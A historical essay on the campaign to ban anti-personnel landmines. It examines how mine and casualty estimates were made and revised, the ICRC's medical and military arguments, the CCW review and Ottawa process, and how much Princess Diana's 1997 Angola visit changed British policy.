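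Estimates for individual countries could be far off. Kuwait was thought to have about 7 million mines after the Gulf War, but clearance teams had found 1.7 million by the time the main programmes ended in 1995. The estimate for Egypt was 23 million until a survey indicated that this figure included every kind of munition, not just mines. A more careful estimate came to about 2 million, a reduction equal to about a fifth of the 100 million mines estimated worldwide.

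In September 1998 the State Department lowered its world estimate from 80–110 million mines to 60–70 million. The new figure was still a rough estimate. Analysts had re-estimated the totals for twelve heavily mined countries, calculated how far the results fell below the United Nations figures, and apparently applied the same reduction to other countries. Landmine Monitor (2005) described the estimates of 100 million or more as discredited, but The World's *Deadly Debris* (2016) still gave 100 million as the top of the experts' range.

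Giannou had included the figure in his list of fictions in November 1997, days before governments signed the treaty. He wrote that nobody knew the number and that it mattered little, because nobody could grow food on a square kilometre of rural Angola whether it contained ten mines or ten million.

A case from Mozambique supports his point. About 10,000 people had abandoned a village because they believed it was mined. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, spent three months clearing it in 1996 and found four mines. Kakar and colleagues had made the same point when they wrote, a few pages after their 110 million figure, that a farmer who fears a field will stay away whether it holds one mine or many.

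### Whether the number helped

The estimate of 110 million mines also made clearance look hopeless and prevention the only sensible policy. Kakar and colleagues noted that deminers cleared about 100,000 mines in 1993, while armies and rebels laid some two million, twenty times as many. At the 1993 clearance rate, clearing the world would take 1,100 years, even if nobody laid another mine. Andersson and colleagues cited the 1,100 years directly after arguing that only a total ban could really help.

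That argument rested on the fact that people were laying mines much faster than others removed them, which would have been just as worrying with 40 million in the ground. But the figure of 110 million was easier to remember, and it probably helped the campaign while the treaty was under negotiation, though nobody has measured the effect. The official correction came nine months after 122 states had signed, too late to affect their decision.

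The harm was mainly to clearance. A donor who hears that a job will take a thousand years may decide not to start, and a programme that counts mines removed will send its teams to dense minefields on land that nobody needs. Karl Inderfurth (1998), the American official in charge of demining policy, argued in *Inderfurth Puts Number of Landmines at 60-70 Million* for measuring victims and lost land instead, and predicted that the problem could be solved by 2010. That was too optimistic, as Landmine Monitor (2025) lists at least 57 states and other areas that still have anti-personnel mines in the ground.

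Its clearance data nevertheless show why the figure of 1,100 years was misleading. In 2024 treaty members destroyed about 105,640 anti-personnel mines, hardly more than the world total for 1993. They also returned 1,115 square kilometres of land to use. Eighty per cent of that land needed no deminers, because survey teams questioned residents, checked records, looked for signs of mines and concluded that it was safe.

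### Putting a price on clearance

Once officials had measured the harm from mines in lives and land, economists could ask whether clearing them was worth the money. Some early estimates were discouraging. *The economics of landmine clearance* (Harris 2000), a study of Cambodia, put the benefits far below the costs. The result depended heavily on how Harris valued a death. Studies of this type used the income the victim would have earned, which was very low for a poor farmer.

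John Gibson and colleagues (2007) challenged that method in *The Value of Statistical Life and the Economics of Landmine Clearance in Developing Countries*. They asked people in rural Thailand how much they would pay to lower their risk of death, and from the answers estimated the value of a statistical life at $250,000. This is the total that 1,000 people would pay to prevent one expected death if each gave $250 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The estimate was many times the lost earnings that earlier studies had used, and it raised the estimated benefits of clearance accordingly.

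Afghan costs show how much depends on this choice. By Landmine Monitor's 1999 figures, clearance there had cost about $620,000 per square kilometre. At $250,000 a life, clearing a square kilometre pays for itself if it prevents two or three deaths, before counting injuries or crops:

620,000 / 250,000 ≈ 2.5

If a life counted for only $10,000 in lost earnings (a figure chosen for illustration), it would have to prevent 62.

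The higher value is closer to what people at risk want, and it is the better basis for decisions about their safety. But it can't be applied to Afghanistan without adjustment, because Afghans were much poorer than Thais and could not have paid as much for the same protection, although their lives were worth no less to them. Deminers also have to choose between sites, and an average doesn't show how much the sites differ. The benefits of clearing a field beside a village may be worth many times the cost, while clearing a remote hillside may never cover its cost.

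### Counting casualties now

In the 1990s, governments and agencies used estimates of 24,000 to 30,000 casualties a year. Landmine Monitor instead counts recorded deaths and injuries. Its 2026 edition, published on 24 November, lists 6,929 casualties of mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) notes that the 2025 total is the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured.

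About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians, and half of those were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year in a row, with 1,891. Syria's total rose by more than half to 1,602 as people went home after the Assad government fell, much as Afghans had in 1992.

Casualties may well have fallen a great deal, but subtracting 6,929 from the old estimate of 26,000 doesn't show how much the treaty reduced them. The older figure was meant to include unrecorded victims, and the later one leaves them out. The State Department's *Protecting Lives, Restoring Livelihoods* (2004) has the same problem where it contrasts an estimate of 26,000 casualties a year through 2000 with a reported total of less than half that in 2002.

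The current totals also combine casualties from different weapons. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, the most from factory-made ones since 2011. The rest came from other devices, including unexploded submunitions and shells, or from unidentified explosives.

Casualty counts still depend heavily on who keeps the records. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, all from a single source, UNICEF. Five months later, with several more sources added, the count was two and a half times as high. For Nigeria, the Monitor counted 296 casualties using a database of conflict events, while the government reported 577 from anti-personnel mines. A third of the incidents behind the government's figure were airstrikes and artillery fire, which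 the Monitor does not count.

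## How medical evidence became a case for a ban

High casualty figures did not make mines illegal. The CCW's 1980 protocol regulated how armies used them. A commander complied by aiming mines at a military target, taking "feasible" precautions to protect civilians and recording the position of "pre-planned" minefields, a term the protocol left undefined. The rules formally covered wars between states, but most of the suffering came from civil wars. Lawyers could judge a minefield by these rules on the day soldiers laid it, but the mines remained dangerous after the enemy had moved on.

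ICRC doctors began their argument with the injuries. Coupland and Russbach wrote of a "worldwide epidemic of injuries", and Coupland saw many parallels with other global health problems. Doctors facing an epidemic try to find and remove its cause, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. In 1998 Coupland refined this reasoning by separating the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of its use. How many people step on buried mines, and who they are, depends on the soldiers who laid them. The loss of a foot or leg results from the mine's design, so better training for minelayers doesn't help a person who has already stepped on one.

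The comparison with disease is loose. Mines do not spread by themselves, and their defenders could blame whoever had laid them badly. Injury counts alone could not make the case for a ban either, because bullets and fragments from shells and bombs had together wounded far more of the ICRC's patients than mines had. The doctors still needed a reason to single out mines, and they needed soldiers to take it seriously.

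### Montreux and the call for a ban

Surgeons had been telling the ICRC for some time that mines caused some of the worst injuries they saw. According to the ICRC's *Mines*, an introduction to the subject in its journal, the Medical Division decided to study the problem from every relevant angle. In April 1993 the division brought 60 people to Montreux, Switzerland, including military officers, diplomats, surgeons, lawyers, weapons specialists and deminers. It also invited mine manufacturers, who did not reply.

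The participants read 25 expert reports, split into six working groups and reached five main conclusions, which Coupland and Russbach summarise:

- Governments urgently needed to weigh the military effectiveness of mines against their human and social cost.
- The people who made and laid mines took no responsibility for clearing them or caring for the disabled.
- Fighters in modern wars often laid mines to terrorise civilians or wreck a country's economy, with no military purpose.
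- Irregular forces used mines widely and did not think the international rules applied to them.
- The damage was growing, because nobody had the means to remove mines that cost a hundred times as much to find and destroy as to buy and lay.

The participants added to the third conclusion that there was "a lack of objective data". The household surveys of 1995 supplied some of it. Some of the figures at Montreux were also unreliable. The ICRC (1994) summary of the results includes an estimate that clearing Afghanistan alone would take 4,300 years, almost four times the United Nations' estimate, made soon afterwards, for the whole world.

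Most participants at the symposium thought a complete ban would be the best solution, partly because restrictions are harder to police than a prohibition. A number of them also thought it unrealistic, because too many mines already existed, the trade was secretive, and governments would agree only if their armed forces did. The military experts found it hard to imagine operations without anti-personnel mines and warned that armies would probably adapt anti-tank mines instead. They thought they could accept a ban on mines that detectors could not find or that lacked a self-destruct mechanism, even though about 10 per cent of those mechanisms failed at the time. The symposium asked for a wider military opinion on whether armies needed the weapon.

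The ICRC sought that opinion from national military experts, who met in Geneva from 10 to 12 January 1994. *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), the study in which the ICRC later answered the experts, reports that they were unanimous. They called mines a legitimate weapon with no known alternative, said their own forces used them responsibly, and blamed the casualties on irregular forces in civil wars. Coupland and Russbach report that the experts acknowledged an enormous humanitarian problem but argued that any substitute would cost more and put more soldiers at risk.

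In February 1994 the ICRC decided to support a total ban, which it now described as the only realistic solution. It argued that the harm mines did to people far outweighed their limited military value. Its hospitals had documented part of that harm, but it had very little evidence that the military value was limited, and a month earlier a group of officers had told it the opposite.

### The dispute over military value

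The ICRC also had to address the military usefulness of mines, because the rule against unnecessary suffering weighs harm against military need. In 1996 the International Court of Justice defined such suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) quotes this definition in its account of how states review weapons. Medical evidence of four operations and a lost leg shows how great the harm is, but not that it was avoidable. If mines regularly saved a defending army from defeat, a government might accept the injuries.

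There was also a political reason. Defence ministries were telling their governments to keep the weapon, and a surgeon could not credibly contradict them about tactics. The ministries had rarely had to support their claims, because almost everyone took the military value of mines for granted. The burden of proof lay with those who wanted a ban.

The ICRC therefore commissioned a military study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and weapons research and then advised the United Nations on demining. He looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but the 1st Infantry Division did it in two. In Korea, Chinese infantry repeatedly attacked straight through the minefields around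 United Nations positions, and UN troops sometimes wandered into those minefields when the fences fell down. An Indian general estimated that well-trained soldiers lost as few as 1 to 3 per cent of their number when breaching minefields in the India-Pakistan wars.

Those wars were the study's main example of armies using mines as the rules intended. The wars were short, both armies were disciplined, and the mines lay in valuable farmland that both sides wanted back and quickly cleared. Blagden found few other cases. This mattered for the argument over blame because the officers of January 1994 had assumed that professional armies generally followed the rules.

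The design of mines connects the medical and military arguments for a ban. A Canadian mine contained 9.4 grams of explosive, while a common Soviet one contained 240 grams, about 25 times as much. In the late 1950s the British developed a mine that fired a rifle bullet, but they never produced it. Blagden reasoned that a bullet wound from such a mine would have put a soldier out of action with less permanent damage. If so, at least some of the harm that surgeons recorded was avoidable.

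The study makes mines look less useful than they were by asking whether they decided wars, which hardly any small weapon does. Soldiers lay mines to slow an attack and increase the attacker's losses. The British general Sir Hugh Beach used a fairer test in evidence to the House of Commons in 1995. He accepted that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly better at delaying an enemy, but judged the gain "not worth the candle" given the suffering. The study concedes that Viet Cong mines may have had substantial success against American and Australian troops, and that irregular forces can use mines very effectively for harassment. Australia's defence minister disputed Blagden's account of Vietnam, writing that Australian troops had fenced, marked and recorded their minefields and cleared them before leaving. The ICRC printed the objection in the study.

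Eight officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the conclusions. Two years earlier, another panel had unanimously taken the opposite view, so the choice of officers evidently mattered. The earlier panel consisted of national experts who cited official doctrine, while the 1996 officers spoke only for themselves and several had retired. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries supported the conclusions. Twelve were from Peru and seven from Slovenia, but none were from the United States, Russia or China.

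The study let ministers who favoured a ban cite generals, and defence ministries that opposed one now had to explain what the mines were for. It did not end the technical argument, which continued after the treaty. *Historical Uses Study* (Friesen 1999), written for Canada's defence department in October 1999, nearly two years after Canada had signed, was still an attempt to measure what armies would lose by giving up the weapon. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?* records that ten officers reviewed Blagden's study at a summit in Nairobi in 2004 and reaffirmed it, and that this time the group included at least one American.

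### Turning wound data into a legal test

Coupland meanwhile tried to make the case on medical evidence alone. In *The Effect of Weapons*, published between two sessions of the CCW review, he observed that supporters of a ban had been unable to prove that mines caused unnecessary suffering. States had banned exploding bullets and poison gas because people found them horrific, without measuring their effects. He proposed to measure what ordinary bullets and shells do to the wounded, use the result as a baseline, and count anything clearly worse as unnecessary suffering.

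Coupland argued that a weapon's health effects should decide how the law classifies it, and that by this standard a buried mine was arguably not a conventional weapon. Bullets and shell fragments hit the body at random and leave wounds of every size, but a buried mine injures the leg and nearly always disables the survivor for life. In his view, this made it more like a blinding laser than a rifle.

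After another ICRC symposium, in Montreux in March 1996, a group of experts reworked his nine thresholds into four criteria. They called the work the SIrUS Project, from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the ICRC published it in September 1997. A weapon that met any one of the criteria would count as causing such injury or suffering.

| Effect of the weapon | Coupland's 1996 proposal | SIrUS criteria, 1997 |
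|---|---|---|
| Deaths before reaching hospital | More than 25% of casualties | More than 25% |
| Deaths in hospital | More than 7% | More than 5% |
| Very large wounds | More than 10% of those who reach hospital | The weapon inflicts such wounds |
| Hospital stay | More than a month on average | No separate limit |
| Operations | More than three on average | No separate limit |
| Blood transfusion | More than 20% of survivors | No separate limit |
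| Disability | Inevitable and permanent | A specific and permanent disability or disfigurement, or a specific disease or abnormal state |
| Target | A particular part of the body or its chemistry | No separate limit |
| Treatment | Not possible in a non-specialist hospital | No well recognised and proven treatment |

Coupland set his limits just above the figures for ordinary weapons, so rifles and artillery were bound to pass. For example, nine per cent of the bullet wounds in his data were very large, and he set the limit at ten per cent. His baseline describes the suffering armies are used to inflicting. Showing that this much is necessary and anything more is not requires a further argument.

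The choice of limit could also change whether a weapon met a criterion. Just over 6 per cent of the mine victims who lost a leg died in hospital. That was below the 1996 limit but above the 1997 limit, so the SIrUS experts listed hospital deaths among the grounds that applied to buried mines. Coupland defended the new limit as a conservative reading of the data. Mines would have met other criteria anyway, but a government lawyer could reasonably ask why the limit had changed.

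Twenty states, including the United States, Russia and China, discussed the criteria at an expert meeting in Switzerland in January 2001, according to Daoust (2001), in *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*. The states did not broadly accept the criteria. Some experts criticised the Red Cross system for grading wounds, but the greatest unease came from the legal objection that a list of medical effects leaves out the military reasons for using a weapon. The ICRC had commissioned Blagden to compare the two for mines. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol*, wrote that the criteria provided "only half the equation". McClelland was the British Army lawyer who reviewed new equipment for land forces, so he would have had to apply them.

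The objection was sound, and Coupland had partly conceded it. In his 1998 article, he admits that weapons built to destroy tanks often kill the crew, but he exempts them from the limits on deaths because armies need them. If military need can excuse one weapon, states can use it to excuse others. States might still have used the criteria to trigger a stricter review of any weapon that met one of them. A similar idea survived at the 2001 meeting, where experts agreed that states should review new weapons rigorously and consult doctors as well as lawyers and engineers, especially about weapons with unfamiliar effects. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* grew out of that meeting.

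None of this could have produced the Mine Ban Treaty, because the ICRC published the criteria in the same month that delegates in Oslo adopted the treaty text. The treaty's preamble cites both the rule against unnecessary suffering and the rule protecting civilians, but it sets no medical test.

### The CCW review and the way round it

France had proposed a conference to review the CCW, mainly to strengthen its restrictions on mines. It opened in Vienna in September 1995. Delegates agreed in principle to widen the protocol's scope, but many resisted a ban or even strict limits. According to the ICRC, they usually argued either that the rules already allowed the mines they owned or that the rules should be rewritten to allow them. The session ended in October without agreement on mines. A second session, in January 1996, refined some modest technical restrictions.

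The protocol that delegates finally accepted on 3 May 1996 extended the rules to civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Armies could still lay long-lived mines inside fenced and guarded areas, but mines laid elsewhere had to destroy or deactivate themselves. A state could put off some of the technical requirements for nine years.

In April 1993, the soldiers at Montreux had expected to be able to accept something close to this. Over the next three years, the ICRC called for a ban, two teams published household surveys, and Blagden finished his study. The evidence may have persuaded many governments, but the consensus rule required every government to agree. In July, Jaksic (1996) summed up the results in the subtitle of *Anti-landmines Campaign*, an article for Peace Magazine: "Not Much Success So Far!"

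Outside the negotiations, support for a ban was growing. States were giving up mines one by one, and the Organization of American States was due to consider a mine-free zone, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"* (1996). Docherty recounts that the international campaign was dissatisfied with the protocol's limited scope and many exceptions, so it pressed sympathetic governments to meet elsewhere. Canada had offered to host them.

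The Canadians avoided the CCW's problem by letting states choose their own role at the Ottawa meeting. Governments that supported the draft declaration could come as full participants, and others could send observers, who could not block it. On 5 October 1996, the last day of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, went further than the declaration and invited everyone back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Nobody had negotiated one yet, and he had warned very few governments that he would ask. The public deadline meant that governments that favoured a ban in principle had to decide whether to sign one.

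### How much the medical evidence contributed

The surgeons' records most clearly influenced the ICRC itself. The surgeons' reports led to the Montreux symposium, which led to the meeting of military experts, and the ICRC called for a ban the following month. This gave the campaign an ally that governments saw as neutral and that could bring generals and diplomats together. Without the hospitals, the ICRC would probably have taken longer to move beyond its traditional work of improving the rules on use.

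The records are less useful for explaining why governments acted. The American suspension of exports and Belgium's ban both came before Coupland published his comparison of mines with other weapons and before Blagden published his study. Campaigners were already lobbying legislators in both countries, and the campaign eventually had about a thousand member organisations in more than fifty countries. In 1995 the ICRC also ran a media campaign with a potential audience of over 700 million people. It had never attempted anything like this, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, a history of its role. Coupland himself cited the publicity campaigns against mines as evidence that strong public opinion influences policy makers.

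The effects of publicity and medical evidence are hard to separate, because campaigners used the surgeons' figures and photographs. But the most influential argument was about harm to civilians, and it relied more on who stepped on mines than on how badly they were hurt. In a paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) says the indiscriminate effects of mines led to the move from restrictions to a full ban.

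Two other weapons suggest that severe injuries are neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban. The Vienna session that failed to reach agreement on mines did prohibit lasers designed to blind, even though hospital wards were not full of their victims. Coupland thought that the abhorrent idea of deliberately blinding soldiers had certainly helped secure the ban. Burns had the worst death rate in the ICRC's records. Of 102 burn patients who arrived within a day, 19 died, or about 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of mine victims. Not all of those burns came from incendiary weapons, but Coupland thought the figures justified the claim that weapons which burn people cause unnecessary suffering. States have restricted incendiary weapons since 1980 but have never agreed to ban them.

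## Princess Diana in Angola, January 1997

British charities had campaigned against mines for more than three years before Diana became involved. At first they doubted that the public would care. Then the Catholic aid agency Cafod ran a small stall at a Christian rock festival and asked people to write to their members of parliament, and 600 did so on the spot. Vallely told this story in *Queen of hearts meets the heart of darkness*, a history of the campaign that The Independent published during Diana's trip. Campaigners later took a petition from 280,000 Cambodians to Downing Street and piled unpaired shoes in town squares to represent amputations. In July 1996 the singer Cliff Richard opened a "land-mine garden" at a flower show, and in October the Olympic hurdler Sally Gunnell joined the campaign.

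Diana had been a patron of the British Red Cross since the early 1980s. In *Detonating the Media*, McCann (2020) names the journalist Bill Deedes and Mike Whitlam, the director general of the British Red Cross, among the people who got her interested in mines. McCann was head of communications at the HALO Trust, the British demining charity that took Diana into a minefield. The Red Cross considered sending Diana to Cambodia, Bosnia or Vietnam. It chose Angola, one of the most heavily mined countries in the world, where a fragile peace agreement had interrupted a long civil war.

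### Four days in Angola

Around 90 journalists and several television crews went with Diana. On arrival she endorsed the Red Cross campaign for a worldwide ban and spoke of drawing attention to a "largely neglected issue", as Anglican Communion News Service's *Princess of Wales speaks out on landmines* (1997) reported. At an orthopaedic workshop near Luanda, the capital, photographers photographed Sandra Tigica, a 13-year-old who had lost a leg to a mine, sitting on Diana's lap.

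On 15 January Diana flew to Kuito, where her hosts warned her not to step off the tarmac, and then to Huambo, Angola's second city. The minefield there protected a military supply depot, and scrap metal in the soil interfered with HALO's detectors. The night before, Paul Heslop, who ran HALO's work in Angola, had asked a colleague to cut up one of his pillowcases and draw the charity's logo on it for her body armour. He later told the BBC that she seemed uninterested at first and would not meet his eye, according to WGBH, an American broadcaster. He realised she was nervous when the journalists poured out of the other planes.

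Diana walked down a narrow cleared lane in a visor and body armour, then pressed a button to blow up a mine. "One down, 17 million to go," she said. Some photographers had missed the walk, so she repeated it at their request. The best-known picture of demining was therefore partly staged, although the ground beside the lane had not been cleared.

### The row with the Major government

While Diana was in Angola, British newspapers quoted an unnamed minister who called her "ill-advised". The minister said Britain was "one of the goodies on landmines" and did not need "a loose cannon like her". *Di hits political minefield* (Smithers and Bowcott, 1997) gives the fullest version of the remarks. Suspicion fell briefly on Nicholas Soames, the armed forces minister, who denied making them, and then on Earl Howe, a junior defence minister. According to The Irish Times' *Tory calls princess a loose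 cannon*, Howe admitted having had lunch with two journalists but said he did not recognise the words. The press has linked him to the phrase "loose cannon" ever since, but he never accepted that it was his.

The government quickly backed down. *Government denies spiking Diana's guns* (Brown, 1997) reports that the foreign secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, told the House of Commons that ministers supported a universal ban and welcomed the princess's support for it. When a reporter in Angola asked her about the criticism, she said she was only trying to highlight a problem.

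Rifkind described the policy correctly. In April 1996 the Foreign Office minister David Davis had announced that Britain would work for a total worldwide ban and immediately destroy nearly half its stock of anti-personnel mines. Whitlam said on the radio from Angola that he was not aware of being out of step with the government. Davis read out this remark in February, according to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament.

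The disagreement was over what Britain should do before the rest of the world agreed. *Land-mine policy derided as 'a con'* (Bellamy, 1996) reported that the government planned to replace its remaining mines with "smart" ones that destroy themselves after a time. British troops could still use mines with a minister's permission. The government also preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a United Nations forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, as the CCW does, rather than commit to the Ottawa process. Davis argued that Geneva offered a better chance of reaching the countries that exported mines or used them irresponsibly. The argument was reasonable, but the consensus rule gave each of those countries a veto. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) reports that Mexico blocked an attempt that same year to put mines on the Conference's agenda.

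Roger Hart, the British ambassador to Angola, described the visit in a dispatch to London that the National Archives released in December 2020. He called the visit a good start to her campaign "despite outcry in British press over perceived policy differences" with the government, according to The HALO Trust USA. The row had little effect in Angola, where the local media did not cover it and the authorities were delighted that she had come. Hart added that she was talking about visiting Vietnam, Cambodia and Kuwait. The Jersey Evening Post describes the controversy in the dispatch as a perceived stand-off between Diana and the Queen, probably misreading "HMG", Hart's abbreviation for Her Majesty's Government.

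HALO presents the dispatch as proof that officials saw the trip as an immediate success. The dispatch is good evidence that the visit pleased the hosts and drew the world's press. But Hart was writing from Luanda just after the visit, so he could not have known whether it would change anyone's policy.

### British policy from the visit to ratification

The visit did not change the Major government's policy. In the House of Lords on 3 February, the Foreign Office minister Lynda Chalker welcomed Diana's comments but defended limited use of smart mines and rejected a unilateral ban, as Hansard records. Nine days later, Davis repeated the policy of April 1996. Britain had proposed a negotiating mandate in Geneva in late January, but it already favoured that forum.

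Support among MPs did not visibly jump either. On 15 January two members tabled early day motions, which MPs sign to show support and the Commons rarely debates. *Landmines (No. 2)* (Clwyd, 1997), which praised Diana and attacked ministers, attracted 72 signatures. The milder *Diana, Princess Of Wales, And A World-Wide Ban On Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Alton, 1997) attracted 41. Eleven months before the visit, *Anti Personnel Landmines* (Meale, 1996), which called for a world ban that included smart mines, had attracted 84. Signatures are a crude measure, because some members may have signed both 1997 motions and Conservatives had an obvious reason to avoid Clwyd's.

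British policy changed because the government changed. Labour had taken up the issue well before Diana did. At the party's 1995 conference, its politicians built a mock battlefield on Brighton beach to demand a ban on producing and exporting mines, and in April 1996 Labour called Davis's announcement a "con". It won the general election of 1 May 1997 by a landslide, for reasons that had little to do with mines. On 21 May the new foreign and defence secretaries, Robin Cook and George Robertson, announced a new policy, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *New UK Landmines Policy* (1997) reprints in full. Cook told the Commons that it carried out a manifesto commitment, according to Hansard's *Land Mines*. The manifesto came out after the Angola trip, so the publicity may have helped keep the pledge in it, but Labour's policy predated the trip.

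| | Conservative policy from April 1996 | Labour policy from May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | No restriction | Banned |
| Export | Moratorium on all anti-personnel mines | Banned |
| Existing stocks | Nearly half destroyed at once, the rest after a world ban or once alternatives existed | All destroyed by 2005 at the latest |
| Smart mines | Kept as an option | Banned |
| Use by British forces | Only if a minister agreed that it was necessary | Suspended, with exceptions reported to Parliament |
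| Negotiations | Conference on Disarmament preferred | Ottawa process, with Geneva for a wider ban |

Michael Howard, the Conservatives' foreign affairs spokesman, later said that the two policies were "virtually indistinguishable". In the Commons in July 1998 he quoted Paul Bowers and Tom Dodd, who had written in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that until the treaty took effect the essence of Labour's policy was "not altogether different" from the Conservative one (Hansard, 1998). They had a point about exports and exceptional use. Tim Carstairs of the UK Working Group on Landmines also worried about the exception when Labour announced it, and told The Independent that troops who have mines use them (*Britain quits a grisly trade*). But as the table shows, the policies differed on the point that mattered most for the treaty. Labour joined the Ottawa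 process as a full participant and set itself a final date, whereas the Conservatives had made their own ban depend on other countries or on new technology.

Britain signed the treaty in December 1997 but took months to write the law that would let it ratify. Howard told the Commons that instructions reached the government's legal drafters only on 9 June 1998, although the opposition had promised in February not to obstruct a bill. Reports spread that the government's business managers would not find time for the bill before the first anniversary of Diana's death on 31 August. Donnelly reported in *Britain to ratify ban on landmines* that, after a cabinet meeting, the government indicated it might use Friday 10 July, when the Commons had not planned to sit, for the bill.

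MPs passed the bill that day in less than five hours, according to The Irish Times' *Landmines Bill passed as MPs pay tribute to Diana*. Cook said passing it was the best way to honour Diana's work, and that members could tell from their letters how much she had made their constituents aware of the human cost of mines.

The haste left little time for the bill's most contentious part, clause 5. It gave British soldiers a defence against prosecution if they took part in joint operations in which a non-signatory ally, such as the United States, laid mines. Howard argued that the clause contradicted the treaty, which forbids members from assisting anyone in a prohibited activity. Cook replied that it only protected soldiers from unreasonable prosecution and that Canada had made a similar provision.

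The bill became the UK Parliament's *Landmines Act 1998* on 28 July. Britain ratified the treaty three days later, keeping a separate promise to be among the first forty states to do so, according to Hansard. This is the firmest evidence that Diana changed what a government did, though she affected only the date of a law that ministers had already promised to pass. They had apparently been unwilling to find parliamentary time for it, and the anniversary of her death is the most likely reason they did.

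### What the visit and her death added

Charities that worked with her claim much more. According to the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), its co-founder Lou McGrath believes she was largely responsible for influencing the launch of the Ottawa process. That cannot be right, because Axworthy had launched it three months before she landed in Luanda. Elsewhere, MAG quotes McGrath as saying of the treaty that "it was down to her". HALO's chief executive, James Cowan, says her visit turned mines from a military weapon into a humanitarian issue in the public mind. That may well be true of many television viewers, but Rutherford traces the shift in the United States to Senate testimony about Cambodian refugees in January 1991. Both charities still use her name and picture to promote their work, which is a reason to look for better evidence, though it doesn't make their claims false.

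Rutherford, a political scientist, also thinks she had a large influence. He argues that her work with British and American charities won public support for a ban and pushed Tony Blair's government to honour its pledge. Britain's change of position then isolated the United States from nearly all its NATO allies. But Rutherford says Davis announced support for a ban several months after the Angola trip, when Davis had done so nine months before it. Without that policy reversal as evidence, Rutherford's case rests mainly on what Labour did, and Labour had already promised most of it.

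He had lost both legs to a mine and co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network, which took Diana to Bosnia in August 1997, according to Euronews' *Twenty years on, Bosnian landmine survivors are remembering the visit* (2017). He therefore knew her campaign from the inside and had a stake in its reputation. Even so, he gives campaigning organisations the main credit, and writes that Diana and the politicians who led on the issue could not have succeeded without them.

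There is little polling evidence on whether Diana's visit changed public opinion, and neither of the two polls cited here shows a change. In February 1997 the Labour MP Harry Cohen cited a poll in which 90 per cent of respondents agreed with Diana that there should be a worldwide ban. He did not name the pollster, and a question that names her partly measures her popularity. Rutherford cites a Gallup survey of 21 countries in which support for signing a ban treaty ranged from 58 per cent in Japan to 92 per cent in Denmark. He dates it to spring 1996, which may be wrong, because nobody proposed such a treaty until October 1996. If the date is right, large majorities favoured a ban well before the visit.

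Diana's trip made front pages around the world, and McCann thinks that the trip and Prince Harry's return in 2019 brought mine clearance more attention than it had ever had. Rutherford cites a study by Richard Price and Daniel Hope, who found that the media rarely reported mine incidents before the campaign became prominent and reported them increasingly often afterwards. Their finding concerns the effect of the whole campaign, which Diana joined near its end. There appear to be no published figures for donations in 1997, but McCann says the pictures made HALO so well known that it managed without a communications team until well into the 21st century.

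The number of governments involved grew quickly around the time of the visit. Fifty had actively supported the Ottawa meeting in October 1996, and 111 attended the first preparatory meeting in Vienna in February 1997, a month after Diana's walk. In June, 110 endorsed a declaration in Brussels to conclude a treaty by the end of the year, according to Humanity & Inclusion UK. It is unclear whether the visit contributed to the rise, because states could attend the Vienna meeting without supporting a ban, and campaigners and Canadian diplomats had been recruiting governments since October.

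Other pressures led South Africa, the main producer of mines in Africa, to ban them in February 1997. A domestic coalition of more than 100 organisations had pressed the government for four years. The defence minister, Joe Modise, told Rutherford in an interview that May that an open letter by retired American generals had also greatly influenced the decision. South Africa's ban brought other African states into the Ottawa process.

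Diana's June speech came too late to affect Labour's main decision, which Cook had announced three weeks earlier. She gave it in London on 12 June, at a seminar organised by the Mines Advisory Group and the Landmine Survivors Network. In the speech, she denied being a political figure and spent more time on clearing mines and caring for the injured than on the ban (Spencer 1997, *Responding to Landmines*). Her August trip to Bosnia also came after the declaration in Brussels. World Bank officials hoped the trip would revive a demining project that was having trouble getting started, according to RFE/RL's *Bosnia* (1997). The trip probably kept mines in the news in a month when they might otherwise have received little coverage.

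Diana died in Paris on 31 August, the day before delegates met in Oslo to negotiate the treaty's final text, as Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) notes. At the opening session, Norway's prime minister proposed naming it after her, according to Rutherford. For days, television showed the pictures from Huambo almost continuously. In The National's *Princess Diana is still the Halo Trust's inspiration for clearing mine fields* (2022), Heslop says "we'll never know" whether governments would have felt as compelled to act had she lived, or whether she would have achieved as much through two more decades of campaigning.

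Diana's death probably had little effect on the number of signatures. If all 110 states that endorsed the Brussels declaration in June signed the treaty in December, only 12 of the 122 signatories joined after June, and most of those had no obvious reason to be influenced by her death. It may have had more effect on the treaty's text. In September, Britain still had its exception for special operations, and a British minister who asked delegates to write it into the treaty would have faced hostile headlines at home. Britain signed without reservations, but it might well have done so anyway, because Labour had always meant its interim policy to end when a treaty took effect.

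On this evidence, Britain and other states would very probably have agreed to the ban without Diana. She made it harder for British ministers to delay or ask for exceptions, and she brought the subject to people the campaign had not reached. This fits Kingdon's view that a symbol reinforces something already under way.

### What the pictures conveyed and what they left out

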